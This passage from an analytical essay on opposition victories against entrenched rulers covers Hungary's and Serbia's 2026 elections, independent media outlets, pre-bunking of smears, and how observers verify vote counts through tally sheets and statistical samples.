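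Hungary's elections of 2022 and 2026 come closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the cross-national studies. The country's ties to the West and Fidesz's control of the state changed little in those four years, so they cannot explain why Orbán won the first election and lost the second. A coalition cannot explain it either, because the opposition had one only in 2022, when it lost. The main remaining explanations are Orbán's standing with voters and the challenger they could choose instead. Magyar's break with Fidesz was an elite split of a kind, but Fidesz did not break up before the vote as Shevardnadze's party had. Regime insiders mattered even less in Serbia, because the students had never belonged to the regime.

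The order of events is also unusually clear in both countries. Tisza had far outpolled every other opposition party before any of them stood aside for it, and most of Serbia's opposition parties withdrew after the students became Vučić's main opponents. In these two elections, at least, the parties coordinated in response to a challenger that was already strong, much as we would expect from Wahman's work.

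## How did voters get news the ruler did not control?

Péter Magyar and the Serbian students became their rulers' main challengers although they rarely got to speak on television. Opposition politicians got less than 5 percent of the airtime on Hungarian public television's main evening news between February and December 2025, and Magyar appeared mostly in a negative context, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026). In the months before the 2026 election, the main news programme of Serbia's public broadcaster gave the ruling majority 96 percent of the time it spent on politicians, election monitors report in CRTA's *Campaigning without the paperwork*.

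Voters heard about the challengers through an independent media niche, meaning an outlet or channel that reaches many voters even though the incumbent controls the main media. Such a niche can tell voters about the government's failures and corruption. It can also show people who want change that many others want it too, which makes voting or protesting seem worthwhile, and it can spread evidence of fraud fast enough for people to act on it. Few outlets do all three equally well, because investigating a state fund can take six months, while coverage of a protest or election night has to be immediate.

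### Five niches and how they survived

Of the countries covered here, Slovakia in 1998 had the largest independent media. TV Markíza, a private channel with an American investor, went on air in 1996 and soon had more viewers than public television. Prime Minister Mečiar's new election law banned campaign broadcasts on private stations, but Markíza could still report the news. Less than two weeks before the vote, security guards took over its building in a dispute over the station's ownership. Thousands of people gathered outside to support the station, and the gathering became an opposition rally.

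In Serbia, the Belgrade radio station B92 survived by sending out its news in several ways, so the police could not silence it by switching off one transmitter. When the authorities took it off the air during the protests of December 1996, it put its news on the internet and foreign broadcasters relayed its reports. It was back on the air within about two days. B92 then sent its programmes by satellite to the local stations of ANEM, an association of independent broadcasters. Many of these stations were in towns governed by the opposition. The regime seized B92's studios in 1999 and shut down its successor in May 2000, four months before the election, but the journalists kept working and the local stations still had news to broadcast.

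Ukraine's Channel 5 was much smaller. Petro Poroshenko, a businessman allied with Viktor Yushchenko, had bought it in 2003, and large parts of the country could not receive it. In October 2004 a court froze its bank accounts and its journalists went on hunger strike. After the fraudulent runoff in November, it broadcast from the protests in central Kyiv day and night. Journalists at the big channels then refused to keep following the *temnyki*, the president's written orders. On state television, a sign-language interpreter told deaf viewers that the official result was a lie. Within days, people who had never watched Channel 5 could see much the same news on other channels.

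Malaysia's opposition had a place online partly because Mahathir Mohamad had promised in the 1990s not to censor the internet, in order to attract technology companies. The news site Malaysiakini started in 1999 and later sold subscriptions, so it depended less on advertisers who feared the government. Najib Razak's government blocked *Sarawak Report*, a London-based site that published documents about the 1MDB scandal, and suspended two newspapers that had also investigated it. A month before the 2018 election, the government made "fake news" punishable by up to six years in prison. Private messages were harder to control. In the Reuters Institute's survey that year, 54 percent of Malaysian respondents said they used WhatsApp for news, one of the highest shares in any country surveyed. When the regulator told internet providers to block some of Malaysiakini's results pages on election night,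 people could still send each other the results by phone.

In Istanbul in 2019, Ekrem İmamoğlu relied on his own social media accounts and a few critical broadcasters, such as the small Halk TV and the American-owned Fox, whose evening news was among the most popular in Turkey. A week before the rerun, he debated the ruling party's candidate, Binali Yıldırım, live, the first such debate in Turkey in about 17 years. Pro-government channels that had been attacking İmamoğlu carried it, so their viewers could judge him for themselves.

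These outlets survived for different reasons, but in each case shutting them down would have harmed the ruler's own interests. Seizing a foreign investor's station can frighten other investors. Cutting off the internet also cuts off businesses and the ruler's own supporters. The risk of such harm protects an outlet only while the ruler cares about it, and it does little to stop someone from buying the outlet. TV B92, which grew out of the radio station, is now one of four national commercial channels in Serbia whose owners have ties to the political elite, according to the Reuters Institute's *Serbia*.

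### Hungary in 2026

The Reuters Institute estimated that by 2026 Orbán's government controlled more than 80 percent of Hungary's media. It had gained this control mostly through state advertising and purchases by friendly businessmen. The latest purchase was *Blikk*, the country's most popular newspaper, in 2025. Only 17 foreign media companies were left, down from 57 in 2010. Radio Free Europe's Hungarian service closed in November 2025 after the United States government cut its funding.

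The outlets that remained had come to rely on money from their audiences. Journalists founded the news site Telex in 2020 after quitting another site in a dispute over its independence. Telex and the YouTube channel Partizán ask for donations, and Hungarians can also give 1 percent of their income tax to a civic organisation. In 2025 the government proposed a law to fine and ban organisations that received foreign funding. It suspended the plan, but the threat had already led to record donations to independent media, and Telex and Partizán received more than any other civic group.

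Scheppele stresses in Pressing Issues' *How Hungary's Independent Media Helped Defeat Orbán* that a YouTube channel was very hard for the government to shut down. The audience was also growing. In 2024, 36 percent of the population listened to podcasts weekly, three times the earlier level, and nearly 93 percent of listeners used YouTube, according to figures from Hungary's media authority cited in The Star's *Hungarian podcasters push back against Orban's media dominance* (2025). Most listeners were young, and entertainment was more popular than politics, although Partizán was in the top five.

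Fidesz had outspent everyone on these platforms too. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, estimates that Fidesz and its allies spent 9.2 million euros on Facebook and YouTube advertisements, 87 percent of all spending on political advertising there. Fidesz lost this advantage, one of its biggest, in October 2025, six months before the vote, when Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union. The companies did not do this to help Hungary's opposition. Fidesz tried to make up the loss by having supporters spread its posts, but Magyar's unpaid posts reached more people.

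None of this would have helped much with villagers who did not follow politics online. Magyar held rallies to reach them, and local groups called "Tisza islands" kept campaigning after he left. Végh thinks this built trust and a sense that people could change something together. A villager who saw 300 neighbours at a rally learned that they were willing to turn out for Magyar, which he could not have learned from Telex.

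### Serbia in 2026

The cable channels N1 and Nova, owned by the international company United Group, were Serbia's closest equivalent to the B92 of 2000. According to the *Reuters Institute study* published by NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, 38 percent of respondents got news from N1 offline, the same share as from the public broadcaster, and N1's website was the most used online source, at 36 percent. New digital outlets such as Mašina and Zoomer reported live from the protests, while the investigative sites KRIK and BIRN covered corruption.

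The students also met people in person. In early 2025 they walked for days between cities, and villagers along the way came out to feed them. The marches served much the same purpose as Magyar's rallies, because they brought the protest to places where most people knew it only from hostile television.

The government's side put pressure on N1's owners. In a leaked conversation published in August 2025, the chief executive of United Group agreed to dismiss the head of its media division at Vučić's request, and N1 replaced its news director the following April. Tageblatt's *Letzte unabhängige Presse in Serbien* (2026) reported that United Group agreed in June 2026 to sell its media to a Luxembourg investment fund with ties to Orbán. The buyer publicly promised to respect editorial independence. By August the investment firm Alpac Capital had taken effective control of the channels and replaced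 their managers before the approval procedure was complete, according to Népszava's *Szerbiában is lesújtottak a független médiára* (2026).

Journalists also faced cruder pressure. According to prosecutors' figures cited in ODIHR (2026), cases of acts against journalists rose from 65 in 2024 to 134 in 2025, and reported physical assaults rose from 6 to 28. The report also describes coordinated bot attacks around the new year that led Instagram to temporarily suspend several independent outlets' accounts. Bot attacks can therefore cut an outlet off from a platform it uses to get around a ruler's control of the news.

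The students won two months after N1's managers were replaced. Their win is probably not a good test of whether they still needed the channel, because the takeover came so late. By then Serbians had been watching the protests for almost two years, and 64 percent of respondents in the Reuters Institute survey got news through social networks. Buying the last critical channel would probably help a ruler more if he did it before the scandal.

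### Does independent news change votes?

These stories can't show how many votes the outlets changed, because people who already dislike the ruler are more likely to choose critical news. The best evidence comes from Russia, where access to critical television depended on chance technical factors.

In the parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. Its transmitters reached about three-quarters of the population. NTV had taken over much of its network from a Soviet educational channel, so whether a town received it depended partly on decisions that had nothing to do with the politics of 1999. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared places that had the signal with otherwise similar places that did not. Access to NTV:

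- lowered the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points
- raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points
- lowered turnout by 3.8 points

Places where people could watch NTV in 1999 had voted no differently from other places in 1995, before the channel expanded, so hidden differences between the places are a less likely explanation for how they voted in 1999. In a survey, NTV viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

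If these effects held everywhere, NTV lowered Unity's national vote share by 6 to 7 percentage points, a very large effect on a party that won only 23 percent. Even so, Unity finished just behind the Communists, Vladimir Putin won the presidency three months later, and in 2001 the state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV.

The second study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), covers far more countries. It combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of mobile internet coverage, and compared how opinion changed in 2,232 regions as coverage arrived at different times. Because richer or more discontented regions might have got coverage first, the study also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of mobile networks, but there is no other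 obvious way they would change people's opinions of the government.

Going from no internet coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in government by about 6 percentage points. The effect appeared only where the internet was uncensored, and it was stronger where the government censored traditional media, as in most of the cases here. Corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers also raised perceived corruption more in regions with coverage. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes as coverage spread, but the gains went to anti-establishment populists rather than to other opposition parties.

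Both studies mostly concern news about failures and corruption. A third Russian study, *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, addresses the other uses of a niche. It used the home towns of students who had been at university with the founder of the social network VK, because VK took off early in those towns. A 10 percent increase in the number of users raised the number of people at the protests of 2011 by 19 percent. But support for the government was higher where more people used VK, so the network did not make people more critical. It seems to have helped people who were already angry find one another.

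It is uncertain how much of this still applies. NTV was one professional newsroom whose owner had his own political allies, so the study measures the effect of a partisan channel that showed everyone in range the same broadcasts. On TikTok or Facebook, an algorithm chooses different posts for each person, and rulers publish there too. The mobile internet study ends before TikTok became important and before campaigns could mass-produce AI videos. It also measures the effect of people getting mobile internet for the first time. Nearly everyone in Hungary and Serbia had it years before 2026, so its arrival can't explain why the rulers lost that year rather than in 2022.

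### Magyar's warnings

Independent news can also fail because voters believe the ruler's smears first. Magyar tried to prevent this by telling his supporters what smears to expect. Researchers call this "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a misleading story or a manipulative technique before they encounter it.

The best-known example came two months before the election, after a website displayed a picture of an empty bedroom. On 12 February 2026, Magyar said in a Facebook video that someone had secretly recorded him there with his then girlfriend in August 2024, and he accused Fidesz of preparing to blackmail him (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary's Péter Magyar calls out 'Russian-style' sex tape threat*). Nobody had yet released any footage. Analysts cited in bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian opposition leader under pressure from alleged Russian-style compromat* (2026) thought he was taking a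 risk to regain control of the story. He told millions of people about a tape they might never have heard of, but if it did appear, they would already have his explanation.

Demeny and Krekó (2026) argue in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* that such warnings led voters to expect the attacks, so they did not see them as revelations. They cite two polls that show Fidesz's messages losing force. The share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, and 62 percent rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war.

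The polls don't support the argument about pre-bunking. Their questions were about war, while Magyar's most famous warning was about a sex tape. They also don't compare people who heard his warnings with people who didn't. Fear of war could have faded because Hungary had gone four years without being attacked. The 62 percent figure comes from Political Capital, which Krekó directs, and its own summary, *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*, concludes only that the impact of Fidesz's narratives was limited.

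Magyar was also already hard to damage. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, called him a "Teflon politician" because earlier scandals, including leaked recordings in which he insulted people at his own rallies, had not hurt his popularity. Many Hungarians also distrusted the media that carried the attacks. In a Reuters Institute survey taken before the election, fewer than a quarter of respondents trusted the news from public media or from the pro-government channel TV2 (Telex, 2026). A smear from a source people already distrust may fail even if no one warns them about it beforehand.

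The idea has some experimental support. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques. Within a day, these users recognised the techniques about 5 percent more often than a control group. The gain was modest, and the experiment didn't test whether it changes how people vote.

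The evidence that Hungarians exposed tricks quickly is somewhat better. On 15 March 2026 a group of young men unfurled a four-metre Ukrainian flag in the crowd at Magyar's rally, and photographers were ready on the balconies above. Within 24 hours the news site 444 had identified the men as members of a Fidesz-linked campaign agency. The company Repsense, whose findings appear in Baltic News' *Study*, scored the spread of the original story at 28 and the exposure at 44. It found the same pattern in every case it documented, in a sample of about 180,000 Facebook posts and comments. The index is the company's own, and people who argue about politics on Facebook are more partisan than the average voter. Still, exposing a trick within a day can inform voters before they vote.

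### How small can a niche be?

The Hungarian audience for news outside Orbán's control was larger than one might assume from the claim that he controlled 80 percent of the media, which doesn't measure audience size. The most widely watched television news was on the German-owned channel RTL. The figures below show the share of people in the Reuters Institute's online surveys who used each outlet for news in a given week, as Telex (2025) and NUNS report them.

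| | Outside the ruler's control | Friendly to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, television, early 2025 | RTL 36% | TV2 21%, HírTV 12%, public channel M1 11% |
| Serbia, television, early 2026 | N1 38%, Nova 24% | Public broadcaster RTS 38%, Pink 20%, Prva 19%, B92 17% |

Online surveys probably miss some older villagers who watch only state television, so the true balance was worse for the opposition. Even so, neither these two countries nor Slovakia, where Markíza was the market leader, show that an opposition can win when independent news reaches only a very small audience. Ukraine comes closest, but Channel 5's audience was small mainly during the campaign, and the larger stations had changed sides before the repeat vote.

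Total reach is also a poor measure, because informing people who already oppose the ruler wins the challenger few votes. Suppose the ruler leads by 52 percent to 48, so the challenger needs slightly more than 2 percent of voters to switch. If independent news reaches a fifth of the ruler's supporters, about one in five of those it reaches must switch. If it reaches three-fifths, about one in fifteen is enough. A small outlet that the ruler's supporters watch can therefore help the challenger more than a large one they avoid. This is a good reason for a challenger to spend two years in villages, and it may be why İmamoğlu's televised debate was so valuable.

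Niche outlets need less reach to show people that others want change, because one credible fact can spread by word of mouth. In June 2025 the pollster Medián found that more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Anyone who heard that had less reason to think a vote for Tisza would be wasted. Pro-government pollsters kept publishing much better figures for Fidesz, presumably to preserve the belief that Orbán could not lose.

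When an outlet reports fraud, its speed and the trust people have in it matter more than its size. Végh describes how the group Clean Voting reported events on Hungary's polling day as they happened, after a documentary, *The Price of a Vote*, had taught people what vote-buying looked like. But Political Capital found before the election that most supporters of each main party expected the other side to cheat. Amid such distrust, a report of fraud from an outlet that only one side trusts can bring out a large crowd of protesters, but it will not convince the ruler's voters that he lost.

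### Did voters need the news at all?

A sceptic could say that people do not need a journalist to tell them that the hospital is falling apart or that food is expensive. Serbians saw the railway station canopy fall. Hungary also had much the same independent media in 2022 as in 2026. Telex, Partizán and RTL were all operating in 2022, and Orbán still won by almost 20 points. Something else must have changed by 2026, and the economy is an obvious candidate. Hungarian inflation passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest in the European Union, and years of stagnation followed.

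Demeny and Krekó answer that stagnation, corruption and poor services were nothing new, and that the government had survived them in 2014, 2018 and 2022 by blaming Brussels, migrants or George Soros. They overstate the continuity, because the inflation was new. But they are right that people cannot tell from hardship alone who caused it. Hungarians could notice the price of bread without any help and still blame the war in Ukraine, as the government told them to.

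Malaysian voters felt the sales tax directly when they shopped, but they had to learn about the 1MDB scandal from the news. Mahathir could link the two only because reporters and American prosecutors had exposed the scandal. In Hungary, Végh reports, people inside the police and the army trusted independent outlets enough to bring them allegations of abuse of power. Without those outlets, the whistleblowers would have had far fewer places to take their allegations.

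Voters' own experience probably did more than news to turn them against Orbán between 2022 and 2026, because it changed more than the news did. But that doesn't mean oppositions can do without outlets the ruler does not control. All seven winning oppositions had such outlets, so their victories cannot show what would have happened without them. The Russian evidence suggests that losing even one large channel can cost an opposition several percentage points, which could decide a race as close as İmamoğlu's first vote, which he won by less than a fifth of a point.

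## How did oppositions check the count?

An opposition that wins an unfair election still has to show that it won. In Serbia, Ukraine, Malaysia and Istanbul, officials counted the ballots at the polling stations while party representatives watched. They recorded each count on a tally sheet, the signed record of the count at one polling station. Once a party has copies of these sheets, anyone who changes the numbers later risks exposure. (Slovak volunteers monitored the 1998 vote too, but Mečiar accepted the official count, so nobody had to rely on theirs.)

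### How votes become a result

On polling day an official finds the voter's name on a register and hands over a ballot. When voting ends, the staff count the ballots and fill in a tally sheet. Party representatives usually sign it and take a copy. The original goes to a district or regional office, which adds up the sheets and passes on the total. The national election commission adds up these totals, hears complaints and announces the result.

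A ruler's supporters can cheat at every stage:

| Stage | How they can cheat | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Keep dead people on it, or add people who live elsewhere | Comparing the register with the actual residents |
| Voting | Bribe or threaten voters, stuff the box, send people to vote several times | Observers in and around the station, though threats may come weeks earlier |
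| Count | Credit ballots to the wrong candidate, or reject valid ones | Observers who can see the ballots |
| Adding up | Alter a tally sheet on the way, or enter different numbers | Copies of the original sheets |
| Announcement | Delay the result, or annul it where the opposition won | An independent total, which shows who won but cannot force anyone to accept it |

*Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a guide for election observers, describes adding up the results as one of the most vulnerable stages, because changing a few numbers there directly affects the outcome. Watching the office where this happens doesn't help much, because an observer there cannot tell whether someone altered a results sheet on the way there.

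### How a sample works

Observers can check an official count through parallel vote tabulation, in which they collect the counts from polling stations and independently add up or estimate the result. In the Philippines in 1986, a citizens' group called NAMFREL organised 500,000 people to try to cover every polling station. The official commission gave Ferdinand Marcos 53.6 percent of the vote, but NAMFREL's tally, which covered most stations, had his opponent Corazon Aquino ahead. Chilean observers could not easily cover all 22,000 stations in 1988, so they used a statistical sample and correctly predicted that Augusto Pinochet had lost his plebiscite.

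Suppose a country has 8,000 polling stations of similar size, and observers report the count from 400 of them, chosen at random. A candidate's share of the vote varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is:

1.96 × 15 ÷ √400 = 1.47 points

If the candidate averages 53 percent in the sample, the range is about 51.5 to 54.5 percent. About 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way would give a range that includes the true figure, so an official result of 49 percent would be very hard to explain by chance.

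The formula does not include the total number of stations, so a sample of 400 is almost as precise in a country with 80,000 stations as in one with 8,000. (Correcting for having sampled a twentieth of the 8,000 lowers the margin only to 1.43 points.) But halving the margin requires sampling about four times as many stations.

The hard part is choosing the right standard deviation. *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, published by NDI, the American organisation that also published the observers' guide, gives the same formula but tells readers to assume a standard deviation of 50 points. For 400 stations, that would make the margin 4.9 points. Fifty points is about right for single votes in a close race, since each vote either goes to the candidate or doesn't. If the 400 stations held 240,000 votes and every vote were an independent draw, the margin would be only 0.2 points. The true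 margin is larger than that because neighbours tend to vote alike, so 600 voters at one station tell us less about the country than 600 voters picked from across it.

A standard deviation of 15 points is realistic, at least for Serbia. For the parliamentary election of December 2023, the Belgrade monitoring group CRTA drew a random sample of 500 polling stations. With 95 percent of the sample processed, CRTA's *Electoral List “Serbia Must Not Stop” 46,7 Percent at Parliamentary Elections* put Aleksandar Vučić's list at 46.9 percent, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. By the simple formula, that margin implies a standard deviation of between 15 and 16 points.

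The method works only if nearly all the sampled stations report. If observers fail to reach remote villages where the ruler is popular, the estimate will overstate the opposition's vote. Observers also have to stay all day, because an accurate count of a stuffed ballot box still gives a false result. CRTA's *Report on Election Day Observation* (2026) covers ten Serbian local elections in March 2026, in which 85 mobile teams visited 360 of 415 polling stations. Because the teams did not stay at every station continuously, CRTA published no turnout figures or results.

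Parallel vote tabulations have confirmed official results more often than they have contradicted them. In Bulgaria in 1990, the opposition was certain that only fraud could make it lose to the former Communists. A group it trusted had done a sample count, which showed that the opposition had lost fairly, and the crowd at a tense rally in the capital went home.

### Would a sample have settled Serbia's result in 2000?

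The dispute in September 2000 was over whether Vojislav Koštunica had passed 50 percent and so avoided a runoff. Hardly anyone disputed that he had received more votes than Slobodan Milošević. The next table applies the sample of 400 stations to the three published figures for Koštunica's share. It generously assumes that the sample average matches the true share exactly.

| Koštunica's true share | Range from the sample | Does it prove a majority? |
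|---|---|---|
| 48.96% (election commission's first result) | 47.5% to 50.4% | No, and it does not rule one out |
| 50.24% (commission's corrected result) | 48.8% to 51.7% | No |
| 52.54% (count by the opposition coalition DOS) | 51.1% to 54.0% | Yes |

The sample would probably have settled the question if the DOS count was right, but not if the corrected result was right, because the range would then also have included the commission's original figure. Observers would have needed to sample about 5,200 of the 8,000 stations to reduce the margin of error to 0.24 points, and even then half of all such samples would have come out too low to prove a majority.

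Brothers and colleagues warn of this problem with a similar example, in which an estimated range of 48 to 53 percent cannot show whether a runoff is needed. In Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum, Montenegrin observers said their estimate was too close to call and asked people to wait for the official result. Samples can be more conclusive when the true figure is further from the threshold. In Peru in 2000, a sample indicated that President Alberto Fujimori had not won in the first round, and under growing pressure the authorities declared a runoff.

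Serbia's opposition therefore needed as many tally sheets as it could get. The authorities kept CeSID's observers out of the polling stations. According to Michael McFaul's *Transitions from Postcommunism* (2005), CeSID posted people outside about 7,000 stations and got the counts from opposition representatives inside. When DOS announced its own total, it knew that CeSID's figures agreed. DOS had an obvious interest in claiming a majority, so agreement with a non-party group made its claim more believable.

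Koštunica had almost the same number of votes, about 2.47 million, in both of the commission's results, but Milošević had about 125,000 fewer in the corrected one. Adding votes for one candidate lowers the other's percentage even if nobody touches the other's ballots, so to protect Koštunica's majority, DOS needed people watching in places where it was weak as well as where he was popular. It had very few in Kosovo.

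Nobody has fully explained the remaining gap between 52.54 and 50.24 percent. DOS may have lacked sheets from places where Milošević did well, or the corrected result may still have contained false votes for him.

### Collecting every tally sheet

A complete collection of tally sheets has no margin of error, but an incomplete one can be less accurate than a small random sample. If a candidate averages 51 percent in the nine-tenths of stations that report and 35 percent in the rest, the collected sheets show a majority, but the true share is 49.4 percent. The collectors cannot calculate this bias from their own data, as they could the margin of error in a random sample.

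Brothers and colleagues generally prefer samples, because an organisation can train a few observers better than many. In Indonesia in 2004, 1,500 observers covered a sample of polling stations, when covering every station would have taken almost 500,000. But a national sample is of little use in an election made up of many local contests. Malaysia's 2018 election had 222 districts, so a national sample of 400 stations would have averaged fewer than two per district.

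Malaysia's opposition relied instead on polling agents, the party representatives who are entitled to watch the voting and counting. Malaysian officials divide the voters at each polling place into groups by age, and each group has its own ballot box and tally sheet, called Form 14. The parties needed an agent for every box, so civic groups such as Tindak Malaysia trained volunteers. On election night the opposition complained that some officials were refusing to sign the forms, but it had collected enough of them for Mahathir Mohamad to claim a majority before the election commission announced one.

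Checking a sample of ballot boxes would have worked even less well in Istanbul in March 2019, where Ekrem İmamoğlu's final lead was 13,729 votes across about 31,000 boxes. If officials had moved one vote per box from him to Binali Yıldırım in fewer than a quarter of the boxes, Yıldırım would have won.

Late on election night, the state news agency stopped updating its figures while Yıldırım was slightly ahead, and Yıldırım declared victory. İmamoğlu's party, the CHP, had been collecting signed tally sheets from its representatives at the ballot boxes. İmamoğlu used the party's totals to say on camera, repeatedly through the night, that he was ahead. The next morning the head of the election board confirmed his lead. Volunteers then guarded the sacks of ballots during the recounts. When the board annulled the election in May, its main complaint was that some polling officials were not civil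 servants, which the CHP could not refute with its tally sheets.

Venezuela's opposition also collected and published tally sheets after the 2024 presidential election. Publishing the sheets lets sceptics check the addition themselves, rather than having to trust the sample of an observer group that publishes only an estimate.

### When the tally sheet itself is false

Copies of a tally sheet reveal changes made after the count, but not ballot stuffing before it, because every copy then has the same false number. Ballot stuffing was a large part of the fraud in Ukraine in November 2004. In the Donetsk region, Viktor Yanukovych's stronghold, official turnout rose from about 78 percent in the first round to more than 96 percent in the runoff.

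Ukrainian law did not provide for domestic observers from outside the parties, so the Committee of Voters of Ukraine sent its observers in as journalists for its own newspaper. Exit polls provided another check. They ask people leaving the polling station how they voted, so they don't depend on the tally sheet. One poll, in which people filled in a secret questionnaire, put Viktor Yushchenko about ten points ahead in the runoff, whereas the official result had him almost three points behind.

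NDI advises extreme caution with exit polls, since people may refuse to answer or may lie, especially when they fear the government. This seems to have happened in Ukraine, where a poll in which interviewers asked the question aloud showed Yushchenko with a much smaller lead than another poll did. Although the exit polls were good evidence that the official result was false, they were not a reliable measure of the exact result.

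Observers can also help measure fraud at polling stations if they are assigned to stations at random. The stations with observers then don't differ systematically from the others in any other way, so a difference in results must come from the observers or from chance. Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues ran this experiment in Moscow in December 2011 and reported it in *Field Experiment Estimate of Electoral Fraud in Russian Parliamentary Elections* (2013). They assigned trained observers to 156 of the city's 3,164 polling stations. The ruling party, United Russia, officially won 47 percent of the vote in Moscow, but about 36 percent at the stations with observers.

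This 11-point gap probably understates the fraud, because observers cannot prevent all of it. The gap could overstate the fraud if officials who could not cheat at the observed stations cheated more elsewhere. But observers covered only 5 percent of the stations, so even if all the fraud they prevented had moved to the other 95 percent, it would have raised United Russia's share there by only about half a point.

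Susan Hyde had found a similar effect in Armenia's 2003 presidential election (*The Observer Effect in International Politics*, 2007). International observers received lists of polling stations drawn up without regard to how people there were likely to vote, so the assignment was nearly random. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian did 5.9 points worse at stations they visited than at others. His official total was just under 50 percent, so the observers may have prevented a first-round victory. In the runoff the effect was only about two points, and he won easily. The first-round effect is surprisingly large, given that most observers stayed at a station for less than an hour. The lists were also not strictly random, so the evidence from Moscow is stronger.

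Observers can reduce fraud without being present during the vote. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, Callen and Long studied 471 polling centres. At about half of them, chosen at random, they told the manager by letter that someone would photograph the tally sheets after the count and compare them with the certified results. *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) reports that the letters reduced the theft of election materials by about 60 percent and the votes of candidates with connections to election officials by about 25 percent. The photographs also showed that the certified numbers differed from the posted ones at nearly four in five of the stations compared. Some of the differences may have been honest mistakes, but the gains went disproportionately to candidates with connections.

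Afghan officials changed their behaviour because they were warned, and parallel vote tabulation is supposed to deter fraud in the same way. A ruler who knows that someone will check the total has less to gain from changing it. But if he knows which stations the observers have chosen, he can cheat only at the others.

During Ghana's 2012 election, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues worked with a domestic observer coalition in 60 constituencies for their study *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (2019). They randomly varied which polling stations had observers and whether observers covered 30, 50 or 80 percent of the sampled stations in a constituency. They then compared unobserved stations under light and heavy coverage to see whether cheating had moved. Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. But party activists moved fraud to stations without observers in areas that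 one party dominated, and moved violence instead in competitive areas.

If officials move the fraud to stations without observers, the observers deter less of it, but their estimate can still be accurate. Suppose the 400 stations in a random sample are clean and officials stuff boxes at the other 7,600. The ruler's official total will then be higher than the sample predicts, which will expose the fraud. A party that adds up all 8,000 tally sheets will get the official total, including the stuffed ballots. Collecting every sheet is better for settling a close result, while observing a random sample is better for detecting false sheets, so an opposition with the resources for both should use both.

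### Pressure on voters

None of these methods detects a voter who obeys a threat. Suppose the mayor tells a woman that she will lose her public-works job unless her village votes for the government. She votes for the government, the staff count her ballot correctly, and every copy of the tally sheet agrees. An exit poll will record the same vote. The fraud experiments miss her too, since observers at the station may not change what she expects the mayor to do afterward.

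In 2026, Hungarian civic groups tried to counter such pressure by sending volunteer "scouts" to the areas where they had recorded the worst abuses over several elections, as Végh describes. The scouts went on polling day, both to watch and to be seen. Clean Voting published live reports, so anyone organising vote-buying risked publicity while people were still voting. Both efforts probably deterred some abuses, but it is impossible to say how many, because the scouts went to places with a bad record rather than places chosen at random. The scouts also could not stop bribes paid the week before. Tisza's large lead left little doubt about who had won.

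Serbia's election in October 2026 had more elaborate monitoring. CRTA's *Live from election day* (2026) promised turnout estimates during the day and a projection of the result after the polls closed. CRTA's observers stay at their stations from before opening until the staff publish the result. *CESID kaže da je do 9 h zabeleženo više od 70 nepravilnosti* (2026) reported that by nine in the morning CeSID had recorded more than 70 irregularities and CRTA had found that 16 percent of stations had opened late. Because CRTA uses a random sample, its 16 percent is an estimate for the whole country, or about 1,300 of 8,392 stations. CeSID's figure counts only reported incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how many went unreported.

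International observers rated every stage of polling day positively at the vast majority of stations they observed, according to ODIHR's *Serbia, Early Parliamentary Elections, 25 October 2026* (2026). Mašina's *Međunarodni posmatrači* (2026) reports that they also noted a lack of transparency in how results were added up, and violence against polling staff, citizen observers and journalists. DW reported that at the local elections in March, masked men with sticks had already confronted observers who were trying to document irregularities.

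The campaign looked much worse than the count. CRTA recorded more than 250 cases in which someone used jobs, welfare payments or public services to force people to support a party, as Ancsy (2026) reports in *Választási szabálytalanságokra figyelmeztetett egy szerbiai megfigyelőszervezet*. By noon on polling day, the most common violation CRTA had seen was of ballot secrecy, mainly by voters photographing their ballots, according to NSPM's *Црта*. Some of them may have taken the photographs only as keepsakes. But phone cameras, which make tally sheets easy to copy, also make threats easier to enforce, because a voter can use a photograph to prove to an employer or vote-buyer that he did as he was told.

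When pressure or exclusion has already spoiled an election, observers must decide whether to publish a projection of the result, because an accurate one can make the result look legitimate. Before Zimbabwe's 2013 election, the main domestic observer network concluded that problems with voter registration, biased media and intimidation were too serious for the count to reflect what voters wanted. It decided in advance not to publish a projection, but still sent observers to a sample of polling stations. The observers found that officials had turned away urban voters on a large scale.

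Brothers and colleagues think that better monitoring of polling day has pushed rulers to do more of their cheating beforehand, through voter registers, the media and pressure on voters. This is plausible and resembles what happened between polling stations in Ghana, but it is hard to test. Observers now spend much more time examining the months before an election, so they would find more abuses there even if rulers had changed nothing.

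## Why did rulers give up power after losing?

A ruler who has just lost an election still commands the police and the army. Vladimír Mečiar, Viktor Orbán and Aleksandar Vučić gave up anyway, Orbán and Vučić on election night. Slobodan Milošević tried to stay in office, and President Kuchma's government in Ukraine tried to install Viktor Yanukovych, but mass protests defeated both. Mass protests also followed stolen elections in Belarus in 2020 and Venezuela in 2024, but did not bring down the rulers.

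### Why a stolen election brings out crowds

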